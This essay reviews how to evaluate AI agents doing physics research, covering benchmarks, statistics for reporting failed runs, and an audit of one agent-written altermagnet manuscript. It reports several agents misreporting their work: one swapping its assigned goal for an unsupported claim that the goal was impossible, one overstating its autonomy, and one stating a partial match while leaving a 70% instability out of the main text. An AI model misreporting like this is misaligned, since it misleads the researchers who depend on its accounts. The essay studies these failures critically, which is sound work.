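For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether an agent reasoned about the physics. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), a post on the blog 4 gravitons about the nine-loop calculation, von Hippel writes that we learn little from the result about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do. (Von Hippel had not seen the logs, and was paid by Anthropic for an earlier article on the calculation.) According to Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate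 out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi solved a problem about how disordered materials suddenly become rigid with Claude's help. Both results are useful if they are correct, whatever Claude understood. Reasoning matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the agent with the next problem.

### Scoring the traces

Some researchers have looked for reasoning in the traces instead of the answers. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest such study. It draws on more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. The team labelled the steps in each trace as stating a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence, judging, updating a belief or committing to a conclusion, then looked for patterns in how the steps connected.

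| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures describe GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are now out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the traces, including its own. The patterns are not always faults. Agents left evidence unused most often in routine workflows (82% of traces), where they generally performed best, and an agent following a standard procedure may have no belief to revise. Leaving evidence unused is more worrying in tasks that required testing hypotheses, where it happened in 60% of traces.

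Ríos-García and colleagues also found that the model's ability explained much more of the variation in success than the harness did. This seems to conflict with Nguyen's emphasis on supervision, although their study compared only two general-purpose harnesses and included no human supervisors.

A trace may also lack a belief update because the agent never wrote it down. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to more hypotheses, without stating what it now believed. It proposes making agents record how likely they think each hypothesis is before and after the evidence. This would make it easy to see which results changed an agent's stated beliefs, but the agent could still write down a probability that didn't influence its decisions.

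### Tests that bear on reasoning

Changing the problem and watching the response gives better evidence. The pendulum again gives simple examples, and each test has a weakness.

| Test | Example | How an agent could pass without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untested parameters | Release the pendulum from 135° after tuning at 90° | A flexible enough fit covers both angles |
| Planted error | Supply the small-swing equation for a wide swing | The error contradicts another line in the instructions |
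| Changed assumption | Make the force grow as the cube of the angle, so that wide swings are faster | The agent inserts the new force into a familiar program |
| Prediction in advance | Ask whether a wide swing takes longer before running anything | The agent remembers the answer |
| Failure of the standard method | Release the pendulum from almost upright, where the usual correction breaks down | The remedy is in a textbook |

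In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a detailed guide for simulating a device that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. They then planted one error in each of four copies. The agent found a reversed sign and a mistake in units without help, but needed a hint to find a missing term in a conservation law.

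The agent never found the fourth error, a missing correction for how pores slow the movement of dissolved substances. One check gave a borderline value, but the agent dismissed it using a conductivity that the same error had inflated. Fitting the model to measurements then compensated for most of the error by setting a reaction parameter 41% lower than in the other builds. The model still matched the experiment, so the parameter had masked the error, as α did in CLAX-PT.

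The agent caught an error unaided only when another part of the guide contradicted it. This suggests it was good at comparing statements with each other but weaker at checking them against physics. But each error was tested in only one build, and the agent was asked to follow the guide. An agent asked to criticize the guide might have caught more errors.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) described imaginary worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so an object moves only while something pushes it. The models had to infer the rules, write them precisely, predict new cases and review their own work. In the hardest world, which changed four areas of physics, none of 15 runs passed. The models nearly always predicted the right direction of change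 but often got the ratio wrong because they slipped back into ordinary physics. When their work contained an error, they missed it in review at least two thirds of the time. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### When the standard method fails

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, November 2026) provides the best recent test. An agent has to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat, and how fast it loses heat to the air. The agent receives data from one heating experiment, may design four more, and fits the results with a simulator. In many tasks the simulator leaves out some real physics, such as a glued joint in the plate or a material that conducts heat better as it warms up. For each property, the agent reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

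The table covers tasks with missing physics and no correct simulator on offer.

| Model | Range contained the true value | Named the missing physics | Ran a gentle heating experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 93% | 93% | 18% |

Astra's use of weak heating in one task is a good example of knowing where an approximation fails. The sample's conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator assumed that it was constant, so strong heating gave the conductivity at too high a temperature. Astra added experiments with weak heating, where the simulator is accurate, and reported 0.70, the true value. Opus heated the sample strongly every time and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Extending two of its fits in a straight line to zero heating would have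 given 0.71.

The results also support the point about stated reasoning. Even when Opus named the missing physics, its ranges missed the true value in 23% of cases. Astra's ranges contained the true value in 82% of the cases where it did not name the missing physics. A grader who read only the explanations would have overrated Opus and underrated Astra.

Hints had a limited effect on the Claude 5.5 models. Telling them to widen their ranges changed nothing, and general advice about scientific practice helped only Opus, and only slightly. Spelling out Astra's strategy cut the typical error of Opus and Sonnet by a factor of 2.5, but their ranges also narrowed, so they contained the true value only slightly more often. The advice worked best when following it took only one action, heating gently. It did not help with glued joints, which the agent had to locate by comparing temperatures at different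 depths.

Nguyen doubted that larger models alone would close the gap in the CLAX-PT case. The results of Weston and colleagues are some evidence against that doubt. Fable 5.2 and Astra design around a faulty simulator without a hint, and Opus 5.5 recovers at high effort, although it writes at least 13 times as much text to do so. But all the tasks are about heat conduction, and specialists know their pitfalls well, so coping with them doesn't show that a model can find an idea nobody has supplied.

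The benchmark also shows that a correct prediction recorded in advance can prove little. Each agent had to predict the result of an experiment it could not run. In every task with missing physics, Astra and the current Claude models gave a range that contained the result, even in tasks where their material properties were wrong. Here too, the test needs to include a case that a plausible but incorrect physical model would get wrong.

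### What excellent calculation leaves undone

Astra solved 98% of the problems in *TheoPhysEval*, but the physicists behind the benchmark see such calculations as a late stage of research. Researchers must first construct a theory, ask the right questions of it and turn those questions into concrete calculations. Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists, told Kagan-Kans that "we've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". Raju added that open research questions remain, but that they don't work as an evaluation.

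Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, hopes that if students spend less time on bugs and data formats, they can learn earlier which questions are interesting and how to approach them (Quanta Magazine, *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*, 2026). Demers says physicists agree most that whoever signs a paper is responsible for it and needs a way to validate what the model produced. Demers follows the research closely but has never used Claude or ChatGPT.

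*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find a question to investigate. The study placed 12 models in simulated rooms with balls, boxes and materials for building instruments. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law of physics was different, and nobody told the models to look for it. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra did this in 16.7% of runs in the altered rooms, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law as often as GPT-6 Astra, but none of its reports met the standard of evidence.

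In one room, a steady force pushed a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object paused the force for a short time. While holding a blue ball, Astra saw the red ball start to move. It postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay and discovered the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

When Yang and colleagues told Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Part of the difficulty was therefore noticing that there was something to investigate, but most runs failed even with the clue. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help. Astra still stopped after about 40, sometimes with its own questions unanswered.

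## How failed attempts should be reported

One run can establish that an agent completed a task once, if the trace is complete and the result is correct. Repeated runs on several problems, with a count of the failures, are needed to estimate a success rate and support a claim that the agent can do such tasks reliably.

A single success can still be important. If physicists doubted that any agent could do a certain calculation, one verified example shows that an agent can. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues defend long one-off tests for this reason in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. They want to know what an agent can achieve under favourable conditions, as an early warning of what may soon be common. They accept that such tests cannot compare agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents.

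### What can go unreported

A paper usually presents one finished run. The work behind it may also include:

- runs that someone abandoned because they looked unpromising;
- topics that the agent tried and rejected before it found one that worked;
- restarts after a crash or a wrong turn;
- discarded drafts;
- weaker models that the researchers tried first;
- papers that a journal or conference turned down.

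Leaving out a run that ended in a power cut hardly changes the estimate of what the agent can do, but leaving out nine topics on which it made no progress changes it a lot, because the tenth, where it succeeded, may simply have suited it. A weaker model's failures don't count against a stronger one, but readers still need to know about them because people may have used them to improve the prompt.

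Peer review adds another stage of selection. As *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out, a developer can cheaply submit many AI-written papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten such papers will be accepted.

Even a published rule for excluding runs can affect a ranking. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 software tasks, five times each. It excluded and reran attempts that hit the limit on steps or output, which affected 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. Opus scored 67.3% and Astra 63.7%. If the 27 runs had counted as zeros, Opus would have scored about 64%, and its lead, which was not statistically significant, would have almost disappeared. Counting them as zeros would be harsh, because unfinished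 work can earn partial credit on this benchmark, but an agent that can't finish within the limit has still failed in a way that matters to its users. Readers can estimate the effect of the exclusions only because the paper reports how many there were.

### How selection changes the evidence

Suppose that an agent succeeds in 5% of its runs. The chance of at least one success in 60 runs is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

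If an agent fails 19 times out of 20, a team that makes 60 attempts and publishes the best one will still almost certainly have a success to report.

Readers know how many runs succeeded and want to estimate the success rate. By the usual 95% convention, a rate is too low to be compatible with the result if the chance of getting at least that many successes is under 5%, and too high if the chance of getting that many or fewer is under 5%. One success in one run is therefore compatible with a rate as low as 5%. If all *n* runs succeed, the lowest compatible rate is 0.05^(1/*n*). If they all fail, the highest is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

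| Result | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | 5% or more |
| 1 success in 60 runs | 0.09% to 7.7% |
| 4 successes in 5 runs | 34% to 99% |
| 29 successes in 29 runs | 90% or more |
| No success in 3 runs | 63% or less |
| No success in 15 runs | 18% or less |

The first two rows could describe the same successful calculation. If the paper leaves out the 59 failures, readers will think the success rate is at least 5% and could be close to 100%, even though the full record rules out rates above 7.7%.

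A few failures are weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. *PRBench* allowed three runs per task, and an agent that fails all three could still have a success rate of 63% on that task. Lee and colleagues found that none of 135 papers met all their conditions, but each agent had written only 15 of them, so any one agent's true success rate could be as high as 18%.

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), a physics benchmark, counted a problem as consistently solved if at least four of five runs gave the right answer. GPT-5 was the only model to solve any of the full challenges consistently. The paper warns that five samples are not statistically sufficient. As the table shows, an agent with a 34% success rate will pass this test 5% of the time.

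### Why runs on one problem are not enough

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. Repeated runs on one problem can come close to meeting these assumptions, and they then measure the success rate on that problem. They are not independent samples of the agent's ability, because they all share whatever makes the problem easy or hard.

If an agent always solves one half of all physics problems and never solves the other half, its success rate is 50%, but 15 runs on one problem will produce either 15 successes or none. Someone who saw 15 successes might conclude that the agent nearly always succeeds. One run on each of 15 problems would, on average, give an estimate of 50%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

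In the tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, as in *FrontierPhysics*, successes clustered on particular tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of 100 tasks five times and earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs. If every task had been equally hard, it should have earned full marks at least once on about 79 tasks and in all five runs on practically none. It actually did so at least once on 47 tasks and in all five runs on 9. The choice of tasks also contributed two to ten times as much uncertainty as rerunning the agents on the same tasks.

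Runs also depend on each other if an agent reads notes from its previous attempt or a person improves the prompt after each failure. The tenth run then tests a different system from the first. The last success may be good evidence about the final system, but the series does not measure a single success rate.

### At least once, or every time

Researchers summarize repeated runs in two main ways. One is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* runs succeeds, usually written pass@*k*. The other is the share on which all *k* runs succeed, written pass^*k*. If an agent succeeds in 70% of independent runs on a task, then for five runs

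- the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%;
- the chance of five successes is 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

A paper could truthfully report either number for this agent. Published results show similar gaps. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) tested whether agents reached a well-supported conclusion on 50 physics tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. The table includes both studies, along with the software tasks and the physics projects in *FrontierPhysics*.

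| Source | Agent | Runs per task | At least one success | Every run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 45% | 14% |
| *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* | The two best agents | 3 | 40% each | 18% and 10% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 47% | 9% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 36% | 15% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Kimi K3 | 20 | 94% | 18% |

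The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On the software tasks, Opus had more problems that it solved at least once, while Astra had more that it solved on every attempt. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest Opus for someone who can make several attempts and check them, and Astra for someone who needs a single attempt to be right.

A claim that an agent works autonomously describes the second situation. Success in at least one of *k* runs is useful only if a person or an automatic test picks out the good run, and that help must then be disclosed as part of the claim, as with the choice between drafts. Otherwise, the relevant number is the success rate of a single run. A claim of reliability needs success in all *k* runs, on several problems, with *k* stated, because even a good agent will fail at least once if *k* is large enough.

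In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that more autonomous agents need to be more reliable. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. To measure consistency separately from success, they calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36.

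In one study, 15 models attempted each task five times in two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. Consistency was low throughout and had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are now out of date, and neither benchmark involves physics research.

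### Three unattended runs of the Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives an unusually open account of unsuccessful runs. The system's autonomous mode starts from a goal in plain text. One agent chooses an open problem and writes a program to check solutions. A second agent tries to fool that program and confirms that the problem is still open. Other agents then search for a better solution, and a separate agent checks the best one without seeing the first agent's program. A final agent writes the report.

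Ganesan launched three such runs on 26 October 2026 and did not intervene in any of them.

| Run | Problem | Known record | Result | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largest set of 16-bit words that stay distinguishable after any two bits are lost | 223 words | 223 | $9.86 | 1 h 42 min |
| 2 | Fewest comparisons in a fixed network that sorts 31 numbers | 180 | 180 | $7.59 | 2 h 38 min |
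| 3 | Largest error-correcting code with four binary and five three-valued symbols | 186 words | 186 | $9.97 | 2 h 55 min |

None of the runs produced a new result. The tie in the first run is not an achievement, because the search started from the known set of 223 words and failed to improve on it.

The first run nearly made a worse mistake. According to Ganesan, without the audit it would have rediscovered a public solution and reported it as a discovery. The agent that chose the problem had taken the record to be 215 words, from a 2026 paper. The auditing agent found a public leaderboard with sets of up to 223 words, downloaded the largest and verified it. It rejected the task, and the first agent corrected the figure.

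In the second run, the agent wrote the scoring range backwards, so a better network would have received a lower score, and no check caught the error. Because the system reports only the highest-scoring solution, a record-breaking network with 179 comparisons would have stayed in the files unnoticed. The error did not affect the outcome because no search found such a network.

The paper also covers 104 earlier search runs on fourteen problems, in which Ganesan chose the problems, wrote the checking programs and passed on lessons between sessions. The agent improved on its starting solution in 39 of those runs, but eight of the improvements came wholly or partly from faults in the scoring, which leaves 31, or 30% of the runs. Of the other 65 runs, 58 matched the starting solution, two did worse and five produced nothing valid. Three further runs were lost before scoring. The earlier runs set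 new records on four problems in quantum information. Ganesan states that none of these records counts as an autonomous discovery, and the paper describes them separately from the unattended runs.

Three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, so they don't show that the system can't make discoveries. The three runs also didn't all test the same system, because Ganesan changed the search instructions after the first run and specified which table of records the system should work on in the next two.

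All three tasks are also mathematical, and a program can check any proposed solution exactly. Physics simulations rarely have such a check, so a failed run is harder to recognize and easier to report as a success. Mathematics may suit current agents better, too. Ansari and colleagues used the kind of harness that had worked for mathematics on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents made considerably less progress.

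### Negative results and unfinished work

A report of failed attempts should separate negative scientific findings from failures to do the work. A negative finding means the agent ran a suitable test and the effect did not appear. It can be as valuable as a positive finding.

Whether a null result is a negative finding or the product of an inadequate test depends on what the test could have detected. Air resistance delays a typical bowling ball by about a tenth of a second over a 100-metre fall. If an agent analyses drops timed to within 0.2 seconds and sees no delay, it can rule out a large delay but not one of this size. Reporting that air resistance has no effect would present an inadequate test as a finding.

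Of the 18 searches in the Infinity Machine's unattended runs, four returned their starting solution without looking for a better one. In two of these, the agents had judged that further searching was hopeless. Only the other 14 searches provide any evidence about the records, and it is weak evidence that they are hard to beat with the methods tried.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, describes a harder case. Its shadow evaluations were based on two unpublished machine learning papers. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing time for experiments, and did nearly all the engineering without help. The original authors then reviewed the papers Claude wrote and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

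One task was to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to use information from inside the model to warn users when new data made it less accurate. The agent considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail.

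Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agent had misrepresented data to support a stronger conclusion. But it had replaced the goal of building an alarm with the easier goal of reporting that its attempts had failed. Both agents responded to criticism from AI reviewers mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

An honest statement of limits shows how far a result extends, but a run that missed its goal still counts as a failure in the success rate. To see whether an agent gave up too early, a reader can compare the original task with the final abstract, then check how much time and money were left when the agent last tried a new approach.

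Kirgis and colleagues required the agent to submit a paper and gave it no option to abstain, which they admit may have encouraged it to write up a negative result. A fairer task would accept "I did not manage this" as a final answer.

### A minimal report

Menzo and colleagues recommend fixing and reporting the number of runs for each test, along with the settings that control the randomness of the model's output. They also want records complete enough to distinguish scientific failures from infrastructure failures. A minimal report needs six items, illustrated here with the Infinity Machine's unattended runs.

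| Item | What to state | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Every start, including pilots and cancelled runs | Three completed, two cancelled at the start |
| Stopping rule | When a run ends, and when the series ends | A $30 limit per run; no reason given for stopping after three |
| Selection rule | How the authors chose the runs and results they present | All completed runs; the highest-scoring solution from each |
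| Cost | Money, computing time and human hours, including failures | $27.42 for model use |
| Failures by cause | A count for each cause | Three ties with the record; four of 18 searches not attempted |
| Retained traces | What exists and who can see it | Everything kept, but not yet public in October 2026 |

The stopping rule matters because a team that continues until its first success will always end with a success. This procedure is legitimate if the paper discloses it. A first success on the twentieth attempt suggests a success rate of around 5%, while success on the first attempt would look much more impressive.

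Reports should classify failures by cause, including at least infrastructure faults, time or spending limits, agents giving up, wrong results and unsupported claims. Negative findings belong in a separate category. It is best to decide before the runs which causes will exclude a run, because it is tempting afterwards to blame a bad result on infrastructure.

A report that counts runs also needs to define a run. Kirgis and colleagues say their results come from five runs: two pilots, the two main runs and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol. Elsewhere they mention an early pilot with GPT-5.3 Codex, which handled the harness badly and isn't among the five. A fault in the harness also forced 14 resets in one main run and five in the other. They disclose all of this, so readers can decide whether a reset counts as a new start.

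### When a run takes days

The main objection to these demands is that long runs are expensive. Showing a success rate of at least 90% takes 29 successes in a row. At the Infinity Machine's prices, 29 runs would cost about $265. With the $3,000 budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for model use, 29 runs could cost up to $87,000. At six days each, they would take nearly half a year if run one after another. Kapoor and colleagues cite a compiler written by Claude that cost about $20,000, and it would be unreasonable to require 28 repeats of that project before allowing publication.

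This is a good objection to making more runs, but it hardly applies to reporting existing ones. Listing a failed run, its cost and why it stopped takes a few minutes if the trace exists. Huang's paper, for example, centres on a single canonical run, and readers would learn much more about it from a list of any other attempts, which would take almost no effort to add.

When researchers can do only a few more runs, it is usually better to spread them over different problems than to repeat one. A claim about a single project is an exception, since only repeating that project shows whether the result was lucky. Even one repeat helps, because if it fails, the researchers can't call the agent reliable on that project.

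A less demanding option is to repeat single stages from saved copies of the agent's files and conversation. This can reveal the weakest stage. Multiplying the stages' success rates also gives an estimate for the whole project, so an agent that succeeds at each of five stages 90% of the time would complete the project about 59% of the time. This estimate may be too high because each repeat starts from a good earlier stage, whereas in a full run an unnoticed error can carry over into the next stage.

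Researchers can also limit their claims to what their evidence supports. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which tests AI on 82 open questions in mathematics and theoretical physics, acknowledges that it ran each variant of its set-up only once and so cannot measure the variation between runs. A paper about a physics project can similarly say, "the agent completed the calculation in one of four attempts, and we stopped after the first success".

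## One published claim examined step by step

Huang's July 2026 research pipeline paper is a good case for trying all these checks because it makes a large claim and publishes much of the evidence needed to judge it. The prompts and working files are in a public archive. The paper also reprints the agent's physics manuscript, with only the authorship statements changed, so readers can check the agent's numbers.

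### The physics

In a magnet such as iron, most of the atoms' magnetic moments point the same way. In an antiferromagnet, the moments alternate and cancel. They also cancel in an altermagnet, but the atoms with opposite moments sit in differently oriented surroundings, and only a rotation or reflection turns one kind into the other. As a result, electrons with opposite spins have different energies, depending on the direction they move in. According to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Scientists confirm a new type of magnetism deep inside a material* (2026), physicists there made the first direct measurement of this effect deep inside a material, chromium antimonide.

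Stretching or squeezing an altermagnet can upset the cancellation and leave a small net magnetization, an effect called piezomagnetism. The agent's manuscript is mainly about the orbital part of this magnetization, which comes from the electrons' motion. Physicists measure it in Bohr magnetons (μB) per cell. A Bohr magneton is about the magnetic moment of one electron, and a cell is the repeating unit of the crystal. Strain is the fractional change in length, so a bar stretched by 0.2% has a strain of 0.002.

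### The claim

Huang claims that the pipeline went from 11,083 recent papers to "a publication-grade manuscript with three substantive physics findings". (The abstract on the workshop's website gives about 9,700 papers.) According to the paper's abstract, the agent needed human help only during the pilot, the stage in which it reproduces published calculations, and this help was "operational knowledge curation, not scientific direction". The three findings are:

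1. In manganese telluride (MnTe), the anomalous Hall effect, a sideways current that arises without an external magnetic field, varies with the direction φ of the atomic moments as sin 3φ.
2. Stretching MnTe changes its orbital magnetization by −1.96 μB per cell per unit strain.
3. In CsV₂Te₂O, a layered compound, stretching one axis while squeezing the other changes the orbital magnetization by −24.9 μB per cell per unit of this shear.

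The manuscript's conclusions combine the two MnTe results into one and add a result on chromium antimonide that is missing from the list above.

### Who did what

The run took about six days and 47 sessions. Each session started without memory of the others and worked from the files earlier sessions had left. Three sessions mapped the literature, five turned parts of that map into research plans, 24 carried out the pilot, five planned and ran the new calculations, and ten wrote the manuscript. The manuscript's author line reads "Claude Opus", and its description of the system gives no version number.

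The choice of topic is one of the more impressive parts. Only 344 of the 11,083 papers were about altermagnets. One of the three mapping sessions found four papers on piezomagnetism that the other two had missed, and a planning session read them in full and based a research plan on them. People had limited the options to calculations that existing open-source software could do on a 12-core computer, but they had not named a subject in the prompts. However, the mapping sessions were shared with an earlier run, and only their reports survive, not their transcripts. Nothing suggests that anyone typed a hint about the topic, but a hint would have mattered most at this stage, and readers can't check the transcripts for one.

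For the other 44 sessions, Huang counts nine typed messages. Four supplied paywalled papers, four restarted or resumed work after crashes and similar interruptions, and one was about the state of a calculation. Despite the abstract's wording, some of this help came after the pilot, while the agent was running the new calculations. Anyone could have sent these messages, so it is fair to call them operational.

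The three additions to the agent's notes and rules are harder to classify. When the agent could not reproduce a paper within its time limit, Huang looked for the fault offline and then wrote down a general principle.

| Addition | Could an outsider have written it? | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Check basic quantities, such as the band gap and magnetic moments, after each step | In general terms, yes | Procedural |
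| Check which electron orbitals matter before simplifying the calculation, then vary the energy range used for the simplification | No | Conceptual |
| Recalculate the correction for repulsion between electrons instead of copying it from work with different software | No | Conceptual |

Huang classes all three additions as operational because they would apply to many studies and do not steer this one towards a result. That is true, but two of them required expert knowledge of how such calculations go wrong. The energy range in the second addition also turned out to be one of the settings that the MnTe result depends on. It is unclear how much the additions helped, because nobody continued the run without them. The orbital check in the second addition cannot have helped, because the agent never ran it, although its rules required it.

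The table of interventions also leaves out the task prompts. The prompt for the main pilot sessions went through nine versions as the pilot's failures became clearer. The last version includes lessons from earlier sessions, such as not stopping a slow calculation too soon, and advice that the choice of pseudopotential (a simplified description of an atom's inner electrons) often matters most. Like edits to an agent's notes, each revision made during the run counts as an intervention. The paper does not report the hours spent on these revisions or on debugging.

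People gave input on the methods when they added to the rules. The agent therefore overstated its autonomy when it wrote in the manuscript that people had no say in the topic, methods, settings or interpretation.

### Following the MnTe magnetization

Ye, Tenzin and colleagues (2025) calculated the most important published value for the pilot, an orbital magnetization of 0.176 μB per cell without strain, in *Dominant orbital magnetization in the prototypical altermagnet MnTe*. The agent first got 0.43, which it rated with high confidence and later withdrew.

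The agent then tried to reproduce the published calculation. Its prompt required it to match every setting, including those in the input files, which were public for this paper. Over several sessions, its result came within 10% of 0.176. The pipeline's usual tolerance is 20%.

The calculation samples the electrons' possible momenta on a grid. When the agent refined the grid from 12 to 16 points along each direction, the result shifted by about 70%. The agent therefore marked this step "NOT PASS", even though its result on the coarser grid agreed with the literature. This is the best evidence in the paper that the agent could judge its own work. The pipeline limited the number of pilot rounds, so the agent went on to the new calculations without solving the problem. Huang later tried more grids and confirmed that the result was drifting in the direction the agent had found.

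The manuscript includes only part of the warning. The agent gives the strain coefficient an uncertainty of a factor of 2–5 and shows that the contributions from some momenta change sign between the two grids. But it reports that its unstrained value of 0.192 is within 10% of the published one, and calls this "consistent with the in-gap plateau being a robust observable". The main text does not mention the 70% shift.

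After the run, Huang concluded that 0.176 was not converged either. To save computing time, such calculations replace the full set of electron states with a smaller set that must match it within a chosen energy window. A sound result should remain stable when the edge of the window moves by about one electronvolt. The agent's result was stable over only about 0.1 electronvolts, which Huang attributes to states missing from the smaller set. The full argument is to follow in a separate paper, which does not appear to have been published by early December 2026, so Huang's conclusion currently rests on a short note and the sensitivity that the agent recorded.

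Ye and colleagues had made sensible checks. Their value changed by about 10% when they changed the main grid, and a second program gave a similar value. But the second calculation used comparable settings, so an error from the window or the set of states could affect both. No measurement confirms 0.176 either. The measured magnetization is roughly 90 to 900 times smaller than the calculated one. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to regions of the crystal with opposite magnetization that cancel each other, and they may well be right.

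The match within 10% therefore shows that the agent could reproduce a published calculation, including its choice of settings, but it is not evidence that MnTe has this magnetization. The agent was also unlikely to conclude that the published value was wrong, because its instructions listed an error in the paper as the last explanation to consider when results disagreed. In the study of 111 papers, where Huang used a different set-up, the agent did challenge published numbers.

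### Are the new results right?

The first finding is the soundest, but it mostly confirms what was expected, since symmetry requires the sin 3φ pattern and the agent cites earlier work that found a similar one. The agent calculated the Hall effect at six angles without imposing the symmetry, so the calculation was a real test of the pattern. The results fit it to within 5.8% of the peak value. The size of the effect is much less certain. It varied from −98 to +400 siemens per centimetre depending on the energy range, and the agent reported 397, from the range where the curve was most stable.

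The second finding depends on three numbers.

| Strain | Orbital magnetization of MnTe (μB per cell) |
|---|---|
| −0.2% | 0.20145 |
| 0 | 0.19237 |
| +0.2% | 0.19383 |

The average slope is (0.19383 − 0.20145) / 0.004, or −1.91. The manuscript gives −1.96. The difference is small, but the headline number does not follow from the values printed beside it.

The sign is a bigger problem. The agent calls the coefficient "sign-reliable", but the slope is −4.54 between strains of −0.2% and 0, and +0.73 between 0 and +0.2%. The largest change in the table is about 0.009, smaller than the 0.016 gap between the agent's unstrained value and the published one, and far smaller than the shift on the finer grid. Errors that are the same at all three strains would cancel in the slope, but the agent's own explanation is that strain changes the error. These data don't establish the coefficient's size or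 sign.

The arithmetic behind the third finding is correct. The magnetization of CsV₂Te₂O goes from +0.0906 at a shear of −0.4% to −0.1085 at +0.4%, a slope of −24.9. The problem is the magnetic order the agent assumed. Each layer of the crystal is altermagnetic, and the layers can stack in two ways. In C-type order, all layers have the same pattern of moments, so their responses to shear add up. In G-type order, the pattern reverses from one layer to the next, so the responses cancel.

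The agent assumed C-type order. It cited *Is altermagnetism in vanadium oxychalcogenides a lost cause?*, in which Thapa, Chang and colleagues (2026) calculated that most compounds in this family favour the cancelling order, but it treated CsV₂Te₂O as the exception. To confirm this, it subtracted the energy of G-type order from that of C-type order and got +0.0036 thousandths of an electronvolt, which it described as "favoring C-type". But a positive difference means that C-type order has the higher energy, so the result favours G-type order, if a difference this small favours either.

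A measurement supports the same conclusion. In *Observation of hidden altermagnetism in Cs₁₋δV₂Te₂O*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) scattered neutrons from crystals of the compound, found G-type order and ruled out C-type. Their paper first appeared in December 2025, about four months before the run. The crystals lacked about 23% of their caesium, so a perfect crystal might behave differently. If it also has G-type order, its response would be exactly zero by the agent's own argument about a related compound, KV₂Se₂O. The third finding therefore probably describes an arrangement of magnetic moments that the real material does not have.

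The manuscript's results for shear and stretching also contradict each other. The agent reports that stretching CsV₂Te₂O along one axis produces no magnetization. But stretching one axis by 0.4% is the same as stretching both axes by 0.2% and then applying the agent's 0.4% shear. An equal stretch of both axes leaves the cancellation intact, and the effects of such small strains add, so the single stretch should produce about as much magnetization as the shear. The zero may come from the software, because the agent had specified which symmetries to enforce and the program removes everything they forbid. For chromium antimonide, the agent found that entering the wrong symmetries made the Hall effect vanish.

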